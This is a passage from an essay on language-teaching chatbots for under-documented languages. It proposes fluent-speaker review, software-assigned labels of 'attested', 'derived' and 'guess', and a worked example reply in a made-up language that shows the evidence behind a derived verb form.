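Even a well-built program only applies rules that someone has written down, while a competent speaker can judge forms that no book or rule covers. Alper and colleagues call for expert speakers and linguists to validate their system's output. A related tool, GlossAssist, records whether an annotator accepts, rejects or edits each suggestion, and adds accepted entries to the list used for later sentences.

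A teaching chatbot could likewise send each new, unconfirmed form to a speaker with its intended meaning, then store the answer and the speaker's dialect. Later learners would get a recorded form. If 30 learners took the same 20-form lesson, the speaker would check 20 forms instead of 600.

Te Hiku Media did something similar for speech recognition. According to WHYY, it trained Māori people to label its broadcast recordings and built a system with 92% accuracy. This is evidence that a community can organize expert review on a large scale, though the result doesn't carry over to grammar lessons. Te Hiku also had 30 years of recordings, which few communities have.

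Speaker review is impossible if no fluent speakers remain. If only a few remain, they may prefer to spend their time teaching people. Speakers also disagree. A form that one family rejects may be normal in the next village, so the record should include who approved each form and for which dialect.

### A labelled reply

A chatbot can combine these checks in one reply. The example answers a learner who asks, "How do I say 'I know him'?" The learner's language is made up, to avoid adding another invented verb to a real language.

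> Neither the dictionary nor the grammar lists "I know him", but a rule in the grammar gives *natemuk*. Before you memorize it, could you please ask a speaker, "How do you say 'I know him', about a friend?" I derived *natemuk* from *temu*, "he or she knows" (dictionary, page 41), by adding *na-* for "I" and *-k* for "him" (grammar, section 12). I'm guessing that *temu* is the right verb for knowing a person. The dictionary gives only "knows", and some languages use different verbs for knowing people and knowing facts. You can practise *nasolik*, "I see him", now, because the grammar lists it as a form of *soli*, "he or she sees" (section 12).

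The learner gets a probable form, the evidence for it and something safe to practise. Practising *nasolik* teaches the same prefix and ending, so the lesson can continue while the learner waits for an answer about "know". The question for the speaker doesn't mention *natemuk*, because a polite speaker might accept a form that merely sounds possible.

The first lines warn the learner because the answer depends on several claims. Suppose the dictionary entry has a 98% chance of being right, the rule a 90% chance of applying to this verb, and *temu* an 80% chance of being the right verb for people. If these chances are independent, the answer has a 71% chance of being right. The whole answer isn't attested just because its stem is, and a reply should give the most prominence to its least certain claim.

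Software should assign the labels, since a model that invents a verb could also call it attested. A form counts as attested only if a program finds it in the cited source with the right meaning. It counts as derived if the quoted rule is in the grammar and the program gets the same form by applying the rule to an attested stem of the right type. Any other form counts as a guess. Without the condition on stem type, *shraitheamar* would count as derived.

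These checks can fail in two ways. An old spelling may cause the program to label a recorded word as a guess, which is inconvenient but fairly safe. Wrongly labeling a word "attested" is more dangerous, and could happen if the word has two meanings and the program matches the wrong one, or if the source is one of the faulty books.

Researchers have tested several parts of this reply separately. In LINGGYM, models gave better answers when they were given grammar passages. Coleman and colleagues built working software that combines words by rule and shows when a word is missing. In the puzzle experiment, people accepted fewer wrong moves when they could compare a precise description with the instruction. That result supports showing learners the evidence, although a beginner may find a grammar rule harder to judge than the colour of a puzzle piece.

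The combination is a proposal, as are the three labels, the substitute practice form and the question for a speaker. The tests of its ingredients don't show that learners would understand the labels or remember them a week later. Some might take "derived" to mean "correct", or ignore the labels and memorize every form in the reply. A developer who finds either problem in a trial should leave out guessed forms and show only the question for a speaker.
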